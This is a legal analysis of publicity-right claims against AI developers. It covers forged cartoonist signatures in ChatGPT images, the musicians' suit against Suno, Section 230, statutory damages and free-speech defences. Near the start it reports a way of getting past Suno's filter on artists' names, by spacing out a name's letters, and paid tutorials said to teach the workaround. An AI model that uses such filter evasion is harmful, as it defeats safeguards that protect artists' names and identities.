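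Suno says publicly that it doesn't use artists' names as a category of training data and that its filters stop users from entering them. The musicians say users can get around the filters by putting spaces between the letters of a name. They also say that Suno used to refuse a request containing a blocked name but now replaces the name with "similar styles you might like" and makes a song anyway. They argue that this change shows Suno wants the business while being able to deny that it does. Another possible explanation is that refusals annoyed customers, but that would also be a commercial reason.

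The plaintiffs' best evidence of advertising comes from makers of online tutorials to whom Suno pays a commission on the subscriptions they bring in. One of them, who said that Suno had approached him with the offer, allegedly taught viewers how to "get around" the ban on artists' names. Another demonstrated a voice that sounded like Justin Bieber's. A paid promoter's demonstration of an imitation of a named singer, with a link to subscribe, is much closer to an ordinary advertisement than anything in Andersen's complaint. But Bieber is not a plaintiff, and Andersen's claim failed because she had no such facts about the artists who were suing.

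Like Andersen and her fellow artists, the musicians suing Suno say their complaint is about the company's conduct, not its users'. But the musicians treat users' prompts differently, using them as proof of what Suno built because the prompts contained only a name. They say a traditional advertiser pushes a celebrity's identity at the public, while Suno's customers pull the identity out of the product by typing a name. This comparison explains the business well but fits less easily with statutes like New York's and Illinois's, which concern advertising, trade or sale. The musicians would still have to persuade a judge that a name typed by a customer counts as the company's use.

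The musicians' choice of laws suggests that they saw the difficulty. The complaint's introduction lists California's looser common law but leaves out section 3344. Illinois law requires a "public use or holding out" of identity. To meet that requirement, the musicians point to the paid tutorials and to Suno's statements that it trained on essentially all the good-quality music on the open internet. A court may find that a statement about all music does not hold out any particular musician's identity.

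They also cite Suno's licensing agreements. Under a deal announced in November 2025, Warner Music Group's artists can choose whether to allow AI recordings that use their names, voices and likenesses. BMG, another music company, announced a similar arrangement in August 2026. These deals suggest that permission to use an artist's identity has value apart from copyright in the songs, and that Suno knows this. The deals don't show that Suno used Isbell's identity, and so far his complaint consists of allegations.

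### A name that the user never requested

No one in these lawsuits complains that a company added a person's signature to a picture when no one had asked for that person's work. The closest example in the Suno complaint is a song that opens with a man shouting "Hector Lavoe", but the prompt was the salsa singer's name.

Angwin's case is closer to Loper's. Grammarly's customers submitted their own writing and did not ask for her. The software selected her and attached her name to work she hadn't done, roughly as ChatGPT did to Loper. The important difference is that Superhuman built a tool to display the names and presented them to customers as a benefit. No press report suggests that OpenAI offers signatures as a feature, and it could plausibly call them a defect. Even if OpenAI profited from the defect, it would be harder to prove that it was selling the signatures.

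James Grimmelmann suggested the publicity claim when Deck interviewed him. He and his co-authors have argued that whether someone sells a product or truthfully promotes it is a separate question from whether they use a person's identity. A bookshop sells Stephen King's novels for profit, and its window display may truthfully say that he wrote them, but neither fact means that the shop has taken his identity for itself. Grammarly credited King with advice he didn't give, and that use of his name could have been wrong even if the company had never run an advertisement.

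The distinction helps to explain why Andersen's claim failed. She and the other artists showed that the companies sold image generators, and they asserted that the companies promoted the generators as able to imitate artists, but they did not show what any company had done with their three names. Loper can show a clear use of his name with one picture, but he has no evidence yet that the use helped to sell anything.

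An advertisement saying that ChatGPT "can draw like Brendan Loper" would be a harder case, because the claim might be true and OpenAI could argue that it merely described the product. That defence would probably fail in New York, because under *Neyland* even a true statement can violate the statute. California's courts might be more receptive if they thought the name was used to describe the product and not to attract customers through Loper's appeal. OpenAI couldn't use this argument to defend the Parton cartoon, because a forged signature doesn't truthfully describe anything.

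Someone else may also use an unwanted signature commercially. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, warns that publicity claims can reach any business that uses AI in its marketing or customer service. For example, a café might ask ChatGPT for a New Yorker-style cartoon and print it on a poster without noticing BLOPER in the corner. Loper would have a much simpler claim against the café than against OpenAI, even though OpenAI's system wrote his name, because the poster is plainly an advertisement.

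### The evidence a cartoonist would need

Customers could see most of the facts that helped Young, Lehrman and Sage, such as a watermark or a voice offered for sale. A cartoonist would do best to look for similar facts about ChatGPT before suing, when OpenAI's private records are not yet available.

| Evidence | What it would add | Publicly known for ChatGPT by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
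| An advertisement or company demonstration showing the signature | The link to promotion that Andersen lacked | Press reports on the cartoons describe none |
| Paid access to the image generator | A business purpose, but no link to the name | Yes. OpenAI sells subscriptions and charges developers for pictures |
| Sales or subscriptions tied to the signature | Proof that the name itself brought in money | Press reports on the cartoons give no such figures |
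| Advertising beside signed pictures | A possible benefit, but a weak one after *Cross* | In part. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users in early 2026, but no press report places one beside a signed cartoon |
| Internal documents about signatures | What OpenAI knew about their value | No. OpenAI has declined to explain how its models took them in |

An advertisement would be the strongest evidence of commercial use. A signed cartoon might count as one if it appeared in a gallery of sample pictures, a launch video or a post by a company employee whose job is promotion. Paid tutorials would also help somewhat if OpenAI had commissioned them, as Suno allegedly did. The example has to carry the name of the cartoonist who is suing, so a sample signed by Emily Flake would do little for Loper.

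Paid access is easy to prove, so it doesn't distinguish one claim from another. Stability AI, DeviantArt and Midjourney all charged customers, and Andersen's claim still failed. Paid access becomes more useful as evidence when the company puts the artist's identity behind a paywall or uses it to lead people to the paywall. A cartoonist could test this by sending the same request, without naming any artist, from free and paid accounts and saving everything on the screen, including any offer to upgrade. The musicians' lawyers made a similar comparison of Suno's free and paid models. If signatures appeared more often or more legibly in the paid version, Loper could argue that customers were paying partly for the feature that contained his name. If the tests showed no difference, that would help OpenAI.

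Sales figures are the hardest evidence to obtain and may not exist, because people rarely subscribe to ChatGPT for a single reason and hardly anyone would name forged signatures as their reason. Researchers could instead survey users, showing them pairs of cartoons that are identical except that one is signed, and asking which they prefer and whether they would pay more for it. The survey should also include an invented signature, because users might just like cartoons that look finished. If they liked "J. Plimpton" as much as BLOPER, OpenAI would have a good argument that the benefit came from having a signature and not from Loper's identity.

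ChatGPT now carries advertisements, and one shown beside a picture could help a cartoonist prove commercial use if its placement depended on the cartoonist's name. For example, a request for Loper's work might cause ChatGPT to show an offer for cartoon prints. After *Cross*, advertisements unrelated to the name would probably count for little in California.

Internal documents could change the case more than any of this. OpenAI may have a record of deciding to leave signatures in the training data because removing them made the cartoons look worse. It may equally have emails in which engineers call the signatures a nuisance and try to remove them. A cartoonist who alleged a decision to keep the signatures without evidence would be guessing, as Andersen's lawyers were when they alleged advertising, and a judge could dismiss the claim before OpenAI had to produce any documents.

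## Who is liable, what they must have known, and what an artist can recover

A cartoonist with good evidence of commercial use would still have to work out whom to sue. The fan asked for the Parton cartoon, OpenAI's system drew it, strangers reposted it, and someone may later print it on a mug.

### Who used the signature

Facebook won *Cross* partly because its users had written the pages about Mikel Knight. OpenAI would have trouble making that argument about BLOPER, because the fan named only a magazine and OpenAI's system added those letters. She published Loper's name when she posted the picture, but she seems not to have chosen it, and she had nothing to sell.

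If she had asked for a cartoon "signed by Brendan Loper", OpenAI could say that she had chosen the name and that ChatGPT was only her tool. That would be a better defence, though not a complete one. Users of the face-swapping app Reface also chose to put their faces on Kyland Young's body, but the company had supplied the clips. In *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let his claim continue and accepted that the company itself could be using his likeness.

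Many requests fall in between. A user might type Loper's name to get his style and receive his signature too, without asking for it. A court could reasonably hold the company responsible for the signature even if it blamed the user for the imitation.

People using image generators once very often put artists' names in their prompts. In September 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator who paints dragons and battles for fantasy games, had appeared about 93,000 times in the Stable Diffusion prompts that the website Lexica tracked. Most people who typed it presumably wanted dramatic lighting and did not plan to pass the picture off as his. When so many people do this, a company can easily blame its users, which is one reason Andersen's disclaimer about prompts made tactical sense. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's new image generator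 would refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, but that policy does not cover a request like the Parton fan's.

Anyone who puts the picture on merchandise also uses the name drawn in it, even if someone else drew it. OpenAI might share the liability if it knowingly gave the seller substantial help. In *Perfect 10 v. Cybernet Ventures* (2002), a federal judge in Los Angeles thought a company that ran age checks for pornographic websites was probably liable for helping some of them use models' names and pictures without consent. But that company reviewed the sites, while OpenAI usually doesn't know what happens to a picture after delivering it.

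Under subdivision (f) of California's section 3344, the owners and employees of media that carry advertisements, such as newspapers, billboards and broadcasters, are liable only if they knew that the use was unauthorised. A magazine that ran a café's advertisement with BLOPER in the corner would probably not be liable until Loper wrote to complain.

### Whether Section 230 shields the company

Federal law may block a publicity claim even against a company that used the artist's name. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so the victim of a defamatory Facebook post can usually sue the author but not Facebook. The section has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes a state's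 right of publicity.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of a magazine of nude photographs, which had acquired some of its models' publicity rights, sued a web host and a payment processor over websites that displayed stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for "intellectual property" covers only federal intellectual property, such as copyright and federal trademarks. It reasoned that exposing online services to widely varying state laws would defeat Congress's aim of sparing them from such differences. On that reading, Section 230 can block a state-law publicity claim.

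The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed by two votes to one in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, learned that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a photo of her from a security camera in a New York convenience store. The majority relied on the words "any law", which are not limited to federal law. It also compared Pennsylvania's publicity statute to trademark law, because both protect the commercial value that someone has built up in a name.

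*Hepp* follows the wording more closely, and the arguments for *CCBill* are mostly about policy. *CCBill* still binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but California state courts are free to disagree with it. The judges in *Cross* did not have to decide the point because Knight's publicity claims failed anyway.

One federal judge in Manhattan read the exception broadly in a 2009 music case, but another held in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023) that New York's sections 50 and 51 protect privacy and so are not intellectual property law. If New York had kept the property right that Judge Frank described in the baseball-card case, Loper would have a good argument against *Ratermann*.

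Where Section 230 applies, warning the company usually makes no difference to its liability. In *Ripple Labs Inc. v. YouTube LLC*, a cryptocurrency company and its chief executive complained that YouTube had let scammers impersonate him. After YouTube argued that the content was not its own, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed his publicity claims in 2020 but allowed him to refile them.

Section 230 protects a company only for information from "another" provider, so a company that helps create the content can lose that protection. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, had warned Meta about impostor pages years before fake cryptocurrency advertisements with his name and likeness began to appear on Facebook in 2019. He sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and in 2024 the judge refused to dismiss his claim on Section 230 grounds because Meta's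 advertising software might have helped create the advertisements.

Loper would say that OpenAI did far more than that. No user typed his name, and ChatGPT itself produced the false suggestion that he drew Parton's arrival in heaven. In *Brooks*, Judge Chen denied Thomson Reuters the shield because the dossiers were its own content. Judge Orrick took a similar view in *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc* (2022), a suit over Spokeo's teaser profiles of people who were not its members. Both companies had at least gathered existing records, while ChatGPT drew a new picture.

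OpenAI could reply that the model learned the signature from pictures other people put online, so its output only rearranges their material. Two decisions help this argument. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati protected Google after its automated preview text ran two legal cases together, making it look as though a man named Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. In 2021 a judge in San Francisco protected the family-history company Ancestry, which had turned old school yearbooks into searchable records and used some of them to attract subscribers.

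O'Kroley's case is the closer comparison, because there too software created a false impression that nobody intended. But Google's preview was made of words from the underlying page, and a reader could click through to check them, while the Parton cartoon had no original to check.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that a program that writes its own poetry goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected by Section 230. His remark was not a ruling. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 when the radio host Mark Walters sued it over ChatGPT output that falsely accused him of embezzlement, and it won in 2025 on other grounds. OpenAI's best case for Section 230 protection would be one in which a user dictated the signature letter by letter, since the user would then have provided the information.

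Section 230 also protects users who share content made by others, so the people who reposted the Parton cartoon are probably not liable wherever Section 230 covers publicity claims. The fan could also argue that she only passed on the signature, and her argument is stronger the more clearly OpenAI created it.

### What "knowingly" means

California's statute applies only to someone who "knowingly uses" another person's name or signature, but it doesn't define what that person must know. A plaintiff might have to prove that the company knew it was using his name specifically, or only that it knew its product contained real people's names. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide between these readings in Young's case. It assumed that the stricter one applied and found his allegations sufficient, because users could search the app's clips for specific people and find clips of him.

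OpenAI would say that its position is different because nobody at the company chose BLOPER or saw the cartoon before the fan did, and an image model has no searchable list of the signatures it can draw. At most, OpenAI knew that its system sometimes produced realistic signatures. The Second Circuit considered similar knowledge in 2010, in a trademark suit by the jeweller Tiffany over fake jewellery sold on eBay, and held that a general awareness of fakes was not enough to make eBay liable. OpenAI could add that if general awareness were enough here, the "knowingly" requirement would protect hardly any developer of an image generator.

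This argument is strong for the Parton cartoon, which ChatGPT made in August, before Andrew Deck contacted OpenAI. It is much weaker for later pictures, because a company that has been told its system forges particular names can expect it to do so again.

*Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc* (2008), a California Court of Appeal decision, shows how a complaint can help establish that a company knowingly used someone's name. Collectors Universe authenticated autographs for a fee and printed about 50,000 certificates that listed William Miller, an employee, on its "Expert Committee", though he had never authenticated anything for that part of the business. After the company dismissed him in May 2004, he complained by email, and the chief executive promised to remove his name immediately. The company went on issuing the old certificates, partly because the replacements had not arrived, and may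 still have been doing so after a letter from Miller's lawyer. A jury found that it had knowingly used his name without consent 14,060 times.

Collectors Universe had typed Miller's name itself, so it could not claim ignorance of it, as OpenAI might. But his case suggests a jury won't excuse a company merely because a fix takes time. OpenAI would stress its efforts, including the warning it now shows some users. Loper would answer that software could read the lettering in each finished picture and block any that contained a reported name, which is much easier than retraining a model. Failing to do this might be only carelessness, which doesn't count as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, though, the Supreme Court treated deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it, and a California judge might apply the same reasoning.

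The cartoonists can improve their evidence with little effort. Press reports don't say whether Deck gave OpenAI the artists' names. Loper could write to the company himself, identify BLOPER as his signature, enclose dated examples and refuse consent. If ChatGPT produced the signature again a month later, he would have a much better claim over that picture than over the famous one.

Even then, he might need a trial. In *Wong v. Golden State Auction*, the judge refused to decide a section 3344 claim in the plaintiff's favour before trial, because the two sides genuinely disputed whether the defendants' use was knowing and whether they had gained from it.

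California's common-law claim doesn't require knowledge. In *Polydoros v. Twentieth Century Fox* (1997), a state appeals court explained that mistake and inadvertence are no defence to it, in a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces. New York doesn't require knowledge for an ordinary claim under section 51 either. A Brooklyn café that printed BLOPER on a poster without noticing could therefore be liable, though not for the extra damages described below.

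### What would count as consent

Consent defeats the claim in every state. New York requires written consent. California requires prior consent, but it need not be written, so a defendant there could try to argue that an artist's conduct implied it.

A contract would permit the signatures only if it covered the use of an artist's name or signature on pictures the artist did not draw, and let the magazine pass that permission on to an AI developer. Condé Nast could not have given OpenAI any right over Loper's name that it had not received from Loper. The usual permission to print a cartoon with its author's name would not be enough, nor would a clause letting The New Yorker use contributors' names to promote the magazine.

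Terms of service are no more helpful to OpenAI. Instagram's terms let Instagram show a member's username beside advertisements, but they give OpenAI no permission. OpenAI's own terms make users responsible for what they create and treat them as the owners of the output. Those terms may settle matters between OpenAI and the fan, but Loper did not agree to them when the fan made her picture. Even if Loper has an OpenAI account, the terms cover what he types and uploads, not other people's cartoons.

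OpenAI would have a weak argument, even in California, if it pointed out that Loper kept posting signed work online after he learned that AI companies were collecting it. Artists sign the work they post so that people will know who drew it, and doing so doesn't invite others to sign the artist's name to something else.

### What the statutes offer

| | California, section 3344 | New York, section 51 | Illinois, Right of Publicity Act |
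|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum award | $750 | None | $1,000 |
| Defendant's profits | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Extra damages to punish | Yes | For a knowing use, if the jury chooses | For a wilful violation |
| Legal fees | The winner recovers them | Not listed | The court may award them to the winner |
| Injunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In California, a plaintiff receives $750 or his actual damages, whichever is greater. Actual damages can include distress as well as lost income. A jury awarded Tom Waits $100,000 for the fee he would have commanded, $200,000 for injury to his feelings, $75,000 for harm to his professional standing, and $2 million in punitive damages. Waits sued under the common law, but his award shows that damages for distress can exceed the lost fee. Loper, who described the forgery as a violation of his personhood, would probably emphasise his distress.

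The minimum exists for people who can't prove that kind of loss. The legislature set it at $300 in 1971, for what the bill's author called "the little man", and raised it to $750 in 1984. In Miller's case, the appeals court concluded that the minimum compensates people without celebrity status for mental anguish, and that someone whose name has commercial value should prove any commercial loss in the ordinary way. A well-known cartoonist could still claim the minimum for distress. In the Western District of Washington, ZoomInfo argued that Kim Carter Martinez could not get it. She had alleged that she was "seriously distressed", and Judge Pechman refused to dismiss her claim.

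The plaintiff can also recover the defendant's profits from the use. The plaintiff has to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the use, and the defendant then has to prove its expenses. The difficulty is showing which revenue is attributable. Collectors Universe charged at least $50 for each of 14,060 authentications, or at least $703,000 in total, but Miller's lawyer asked the jury for only $1 each, and the jury awarded that. If a developer paid OpenAI ten cents a picture, 1,000 pictures signed BLOPER would bring in $100, and OpenAI would argue that most of that had nothing to do with Loper.

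Legal fees matter more than any of these sums in a small case. The statute makes the losing side pay the winner's fees, so a lawyer might take a $750 claim against OpenAI, but an artist who lost would owe OpenAI's fees. Kierin Kirby, the singer of Deee-Lite, sued Sega over a video game character she thought imitated her. She lost on free-speech grounds in 2006 and had to pay Sega about $608,000 in fees.

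New York's remedies are simpler. The statute, as printed in *Right of Publicity* (Beebe, 2015), lets a plaintiff seek an order to stop the use and recover damages for any injury. If the defendant acted knowingly, the jury may add exemplary damages as punishment. A plaintiff has one year to sue in New York, compared with two in California, so a New York claim over the Parton cartoon would expire in August 2027.

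Many cartoonists might care more about stopping the signatures than about money. According to the law firm Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California amendment on 10 October 2025 that explicitly mentions injunctions and temporary restraining orders. Hunton also says that the amendment extends liability to digital replicas, but the current text of section 3344 doesn't mention them. An analysis for the California Legislature acknowledged that courts could already grant injunctions in these cases. The new part is that, since 1 January 2026, a defendant whom a court orders to remove a person's name or signature has had two business days to comply, unless the order says otherwise.

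Two days is too short to retrain an image model, but it might be enough to add BLOPER to a filter. An order against OpenAI would not remove the Parton cartoon from Facebook or from people's phones. In federal court, OpenAI could argue that the state's deadline doesn't apply because federal rules govern temporary orders there.

### One award or one for every picture

If Loper won under section 3344 but proved no actual damages, and OpenAI's profits from his name were negligible, he would receive the statutory minimum of $750. Fifteen cartoonists in the same position would receive $11,250 in total. Fifteen people are usually too few for a class action in federal court, but they could sue together under their own names. The more than 15 artists Deck counted include some who have died, and their heirs would have to sue under a separate California statute with the same minimum. Many of the others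 may live in New York, whose law has no minimum.

An award of $11,250 would be a small penalty for an AI company, but the total would grow quickly if each picture earned a separate award. Nobody has published a count of the pictures. Actu Alt Plus found more than a dozen with Pat Byrnes's name, and TechSpot reports that Loper found several of his own on a Reddit forum over the summer.

| Signed pictures per artist | One artist, one award | One artist, an award per picture | 15 artists, one award each | 15 artists, an award per picture |
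|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | $750 | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| 12 | $750 | $9,000 | $11,250 | $135,000 |
| 1,000 | $750 | $750,000 | $11,250 | $11,250,000 |

Miller asked for an award per certificate. The first trial judge agreed, which would have produced $750 for each of 14,060 certificates, or $10,545,000. A second judge, who presided over the jury trial, thought this was excessive and violated the company's constitutional rights. At both sides' request, he entered an award of zero so they could appeal at once. Loeb & Loeb's *Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc* (2008), a law firm's summary, notes that the appeals court ruled against Miller in 2007, reconsidered, and reached the same result.

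The court agreed that the certificates were separate transactions, each for a different item and customer. California's single-publication rule, which gives a plaintiff one claim for a whole print run of a newspaper, therefore did not apply. But the court held that Miller still had only one claim, because all the certificates were part of a single plan to present him as a member of the panel, and his worry about his reputation began with the first one. He could accept $750 plus the $14,060 in profits, or have a new trial.

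Earlier federal judgments had differed on whether to award $750 per photograph or per person. One court awarded it for each of 101 photographs, and another for each of four models who appeared in six photographs. The appeals court in *Miller* gave those rulings little weight because neither defendant had contested the claim. California's Supreme Court declined to review *Miller*, which remains the main authority on the question.

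Loper could try to distinguish Miller's case by arguing that Collectors Universe printed Miller's name on identical cards, whereas ChatGPT draws a different cartoon for each user, with no common plan to use Loper's name. But that argument would make a knowing use harder to prove. For that, he would want to show that OpenAI learned of the signatures and decided to carry on, and that single decision looks a lot like the common plan that limited Miller to one award.

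The appeals court said that the number of pictures could still affect actual and punitive damages. Miller had given up his claim for punitive damages before the jury heard any evidence, and had offered no proof of actual harm, because he expected the multiplication to produce a large award. A cartoonist would do better to seek punitive damages, offer proof of actual harm, and keep the common-law claim that Miller also dropped.

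## Free-speech limits on publicity claims

A cartoonist who proves every element of a publicity claim can still lose, because the First Amendment limits how far state law can restrict speech. Its protection is strong for cartoons and weak for advertisements, so a claim over a picture itself is harder to win than one over a picture used to sell something else.

### Why a cartoon for sale is still speech

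Gary Saderup, whose Three Stooges T-shirts counted as products under California's statute, also argued that he had a constitutional right to sell them. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court agreed with much of his argument. The court said that a drawing, like a newspaper, keeps its free-speech protection when it is sold, even if it has no clear message or appears on a T-shirt. A lower court had thought that copies made for profit were not speech, but the Supreme Court pointed out that nobody would say this of a printed book.

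Advertisements get less free-speech protection than art. States can ban misleading ones and regulate even truthful ones more freely. This helped Tom Waits and Bette Midler, who sued over advertisements for corn chips and cars.

When the claim concerns a picture, a judge has to balance the right of publicity against free speech. Celebrities figure in public debate about culture and values, so one who could forbid unwelcome portraits could suppress criticism that libel law allows. The court therefore described the right of publicity as an economic right, which lets celebrities control the merchandising of their fame but not what people say about them. That description fits Loper's remark that his signature is a brand better than it fits his remark about his personhood.

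Free-speech defenses don't always succeed. In its only decision on the right of publicity, in 1977, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect a television station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act without his consent.

### California's transformative-use test

The California court borrowed part of its solution from copyright's fair-use doctrine. An artist has a defence if the work adds enough new expression to become more than a celebrity's likeness. The Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2003) treat this as an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove.

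The Ninth Circuit's *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013) lists five factors from the Saderup opinion:

1. Whether the likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or is the "very sum and substance" of it.
2. Whether the work is mainly the defendant's own expression of something other than the likeness. A judge considers whether a likely buyer wants a picture of the celebrity or a work by that artist.
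3. Whether the imitative or the creative elements predominate. This is a question of quantity, so that judges don't have to rate the art.
4. In close cases, whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame.
5. Whether the artist has subordinated skill to making a conventional portrait that exploits that fame.

Saderup had drawn celebrities in charcoal for more than 25 years, and nobody doubted his skill. But his portraits were literal and people bought them because of the Stooges, so he had to pay $75,000 in profits and $150,000 in legal fees. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley might well be protected, because Warhol had turned them into a comment on celebrity. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges only measure quantity. Warhol worked from existing photographs and often changed little in them,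 so a judge has to recognise what he was saying.

Part of the opinion helps Loper. The court worried that protecting Saderup's drawings would limit the right of publicity to "cases of falsified celebrity endorsements". The judges evidently assumed the right would survive in those cases, and a forged signature has a lot in common with a false endorsement.

In a footnote, the court left open whether a fan who made not-for-profit T-shirts as a tribute to a recently dead rock musician would deserve more protection than Saderup did. This helps the Parton fan, who did nearly the same thing with a cartoon.

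### Two comics with opposite results

In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the California Supreme Court considered a suit by Johnny and Edgar Winter, musicians from Texas with long white hair and albino features. A DC Comics series about Jonah Hex had introduced two pale, white-haired villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who were half human and half worm. Hex and his companions shot them in an underground gun battle.

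The court ruled unanimously for DC. The judges thought the comics used the Winters only as raw material for a larger story, and that fans who wanted a picture of the brothers would not accept the worm characters as a substitute. The ruling did not depend on whether the comics counted as parody, or whether DC had used the Winters' fame to increase sales. The judges left open a separate claim that DC's advertising had falsely implied the brothers' endorsement.

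The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund and groups representing authors, publishers and film studios supported DC. Cartoonists are among the people most likely to need the free-speech defence, so weakening it to help Loper could hurt other cartoonists.

Eight weeks later, the Missouri Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision*. Todd McFarlane's comic *Spawn* had a villain called Tony Twist, a Mafia boss. The real Tony Twist was an ice hockey player known for fighting. The two did not look alike, but McFarlane had told readers where the name came from and promised to use more hockey players' names. He also licensed *Spawn* hockey pucks and jerseys. A sports nutrition company withdrew a $100,000 endorsement offer after one of its executives learned of the character.

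The Missouri judges thought California's test gave too little weight to works that are both expressive and commercial, so they adopted a "predominant use" test. Under this test, a person can sue over a product that mainly exploits the commercial value of their identity, even if the product contains some expression. If the product's main purpose is to comment on the person, free speech counts for more. McFarlane's side had conceded that the character was neither a parody of Twist nor a comment on him, perhaps to avoid a libel claim. The court concluded that the name had become mainly "a ploy to sell comic books".

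A jury had awarded Twist $24.5 million, but the court ordered a new trial because the instructions had allowed a verdict against McFarlane even if his commercial gain was accidental. McFarlane had testified that he used the name because it was "pretty cool" and easy to remember. Twist won $15 million at the second trial. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld that award in *Doe v. McFarlane*, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Court rejects First Amendment protection for comic book* (2006).

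The Winters lost because DC had transformed their likenesses, while Twist won because McFarlane had used his name to help sell comics. McFarlane would have had a good chance in California, because the character with Twist's name was a Mafia boss in a fantasy about a dead assassin. Missouri's approach has an obvious weakness, since most artists hope their work will sell. *The Right of Publicity in Missouri*, an article by the law firm Lewis Rice, describes the Twist ruling as widely discredited and probably limited to its unusual facts.

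Still, *Doe* is the closer comparison for a cartoon signature, because both disputes concern a real name attached to a drawing that doesn't show the person named. Loper would have difficulty proving intent, though. McFarlane chose Twist's name and talked about it in print, while OpenAI could say that BLOPER was an accident. A Missouri cartoonist could also sue for misappropriation of name, which, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap, is a separate claim in the state and requires no commercial use.

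### The quarterback without a name

The NCAA case concerned Electronic Arts (EA) video games about college football. EA tried to reproduce every team as accurately as it could, even sending detailed questionnaires to the teams' equipment managers. The plaintiff, Sam Keller, was Arizona State University's starting quarterback in 2005. EA's virtual quarterback for that team had his number, height, weight, skin tone, hair, throwing hand, playing style and home state. The game left his name off the shirt, but users could upload it.

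EA argued that the game as a whole was highly creative and that users could alter the players. The Ninth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to end the case early, because the game showed Keller doing what he was known for, in the same setting. The majority relied on a California ruling against the game *Band Hero*, which showed members of the band No Doubt performing rock songs. By contrast, Kierin Kirby had lost to Sega because its character was a 25th-century space reporter.

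Judge Sidney Thomas dissented, arguing that the court should consider the game as a whole. He stressed that it contained very many players and that nobody had shown that Keller's own fame sold any copies. The majority answered that EA wouldn't have taken such trouble over the likenesses if they had no value.

The dissent has a point about realism, since a film about a quarterback also shows him playing football, and nobody expects the director to change him into something else. Tushnet (2013), in *Keller v. EA*, agreed with another law professor, Tyler Ochoa, that the judges were treating games worse than other media. The majority thought films and books were different because their buyers may want the artist's work more than a copy of the person.

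For a forged signature, the important dispute is whether a judge looks at the whole work or at what the defendant did with the plaintiff's identity. If the judge considers the whole Parton cartoon, the signature is only six letters in a corner, and nearly everything else is new expression. If the judge follows the NCAA majority and looks at the identity, BLOPER is an exact copy of Loper's pen name in its usual place.

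EA also asked for a rule more generous to defendants, from Ginger Rogers's suit over the title of a Fellini film. That rule lets a film's title include a celebrity's name unless the name is "wholly unrelated" to the film or the title is a disguised advertisement. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply it to publicity claims. Loper might have done well under it anyway, since he has no connection with a cartoon he didn't draw.

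### New York's exemptions for news and art

New York's courts protect speech by reading the statute narrowly. They hold that newsworthy matter, including entertainment, doesn't count as "advertising" or "trade", even when the publisher makes a profit.

In *Foster v Svenson* (2015), New York's Appellate Division, First Department, extended this exemption to art. For about a year, the photographer Arne Svenson had secretly photographed people in the glass-fronted building opposite his Manhattan apartment. Martha Foster and her husband sued after learning that his exhibition, "The Neighbors", included recognisable pictures of their children, aged three and one, and that the prints were for sale. The court held that the photographs were art, so selling them was not trade, and that Svenson could use them to advertise the exhibition. It dismissed the suit, but found his conduct disturbing and urged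 the legislature to reconsider the law.

The judges relied partly on *Altbach v. Kulon* (2003), in which an artist painted a town justice as a devil with a horn and tail and put the painting on flyers for his gallery, next to a real photograph of the justice. Another New York appeals court protected the painting and also the photograph, which helped readers understand the caricature.

The exemption has limits that could help Loper. It doesn't cover an advertisement disguised as news, or a name or picture with no real relationship to the work. The *Foster* judges reasoned that an unrelated picture can only be there to help sell the work. Loper's name has no real relationship to the Parton cartoon. OpenAI might reply that the fan had asked for the style of a magazine Loper draws for, but that would be a reason to imitate the magazine, not to name Loper as the author.

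Falsehood can also support a claim. In 1967 New York's highest court upheld a claim by the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn over a children's biography full of invented scenes and dialogue. Later decisions have kept that ruling narrow, and a plaintiff like Loper might have to show that the defendant knew the attribution was false or didn't care whether it was.

The *Foster* judges noted that the state's highest court had not decided whether art is exempt, and they accepted that a plaintiff may sometimes dispute whether something is art. The parents had conceded that Svenson's photographs were art, but a cartoonist suing over an AI-generated picture would not have to concede that it was.

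### Early challenges in California

A defendant in California can raise free speech almost at once. The state's anti-SLAPP law (the letters stand for "strategic lawsuit against public participation") targets suits that people bring to punish or deter speech. It works in two steps:

1. The defendant shows that the suit arises from an act in furtherance of free speech "in connection with a public issue".
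2. The plaintiff then has to show a reasonable probability of winning, with enough evidence to support a judgment if a jury believed it.

If the plaintiff fails, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees, which is a serious risk for an artist with a weak case.

Transformative use often involves disputed facts, so at this stage the defence succeeds only if no reasonable jury could reject it. Hallmark did not meet that standard for a birthday card that put a photograph of Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body. The card resembled an episode of her reality show in which she worked as a waitress, and the Ninth Circuit thought a jury could find that it added too little to be transformative.

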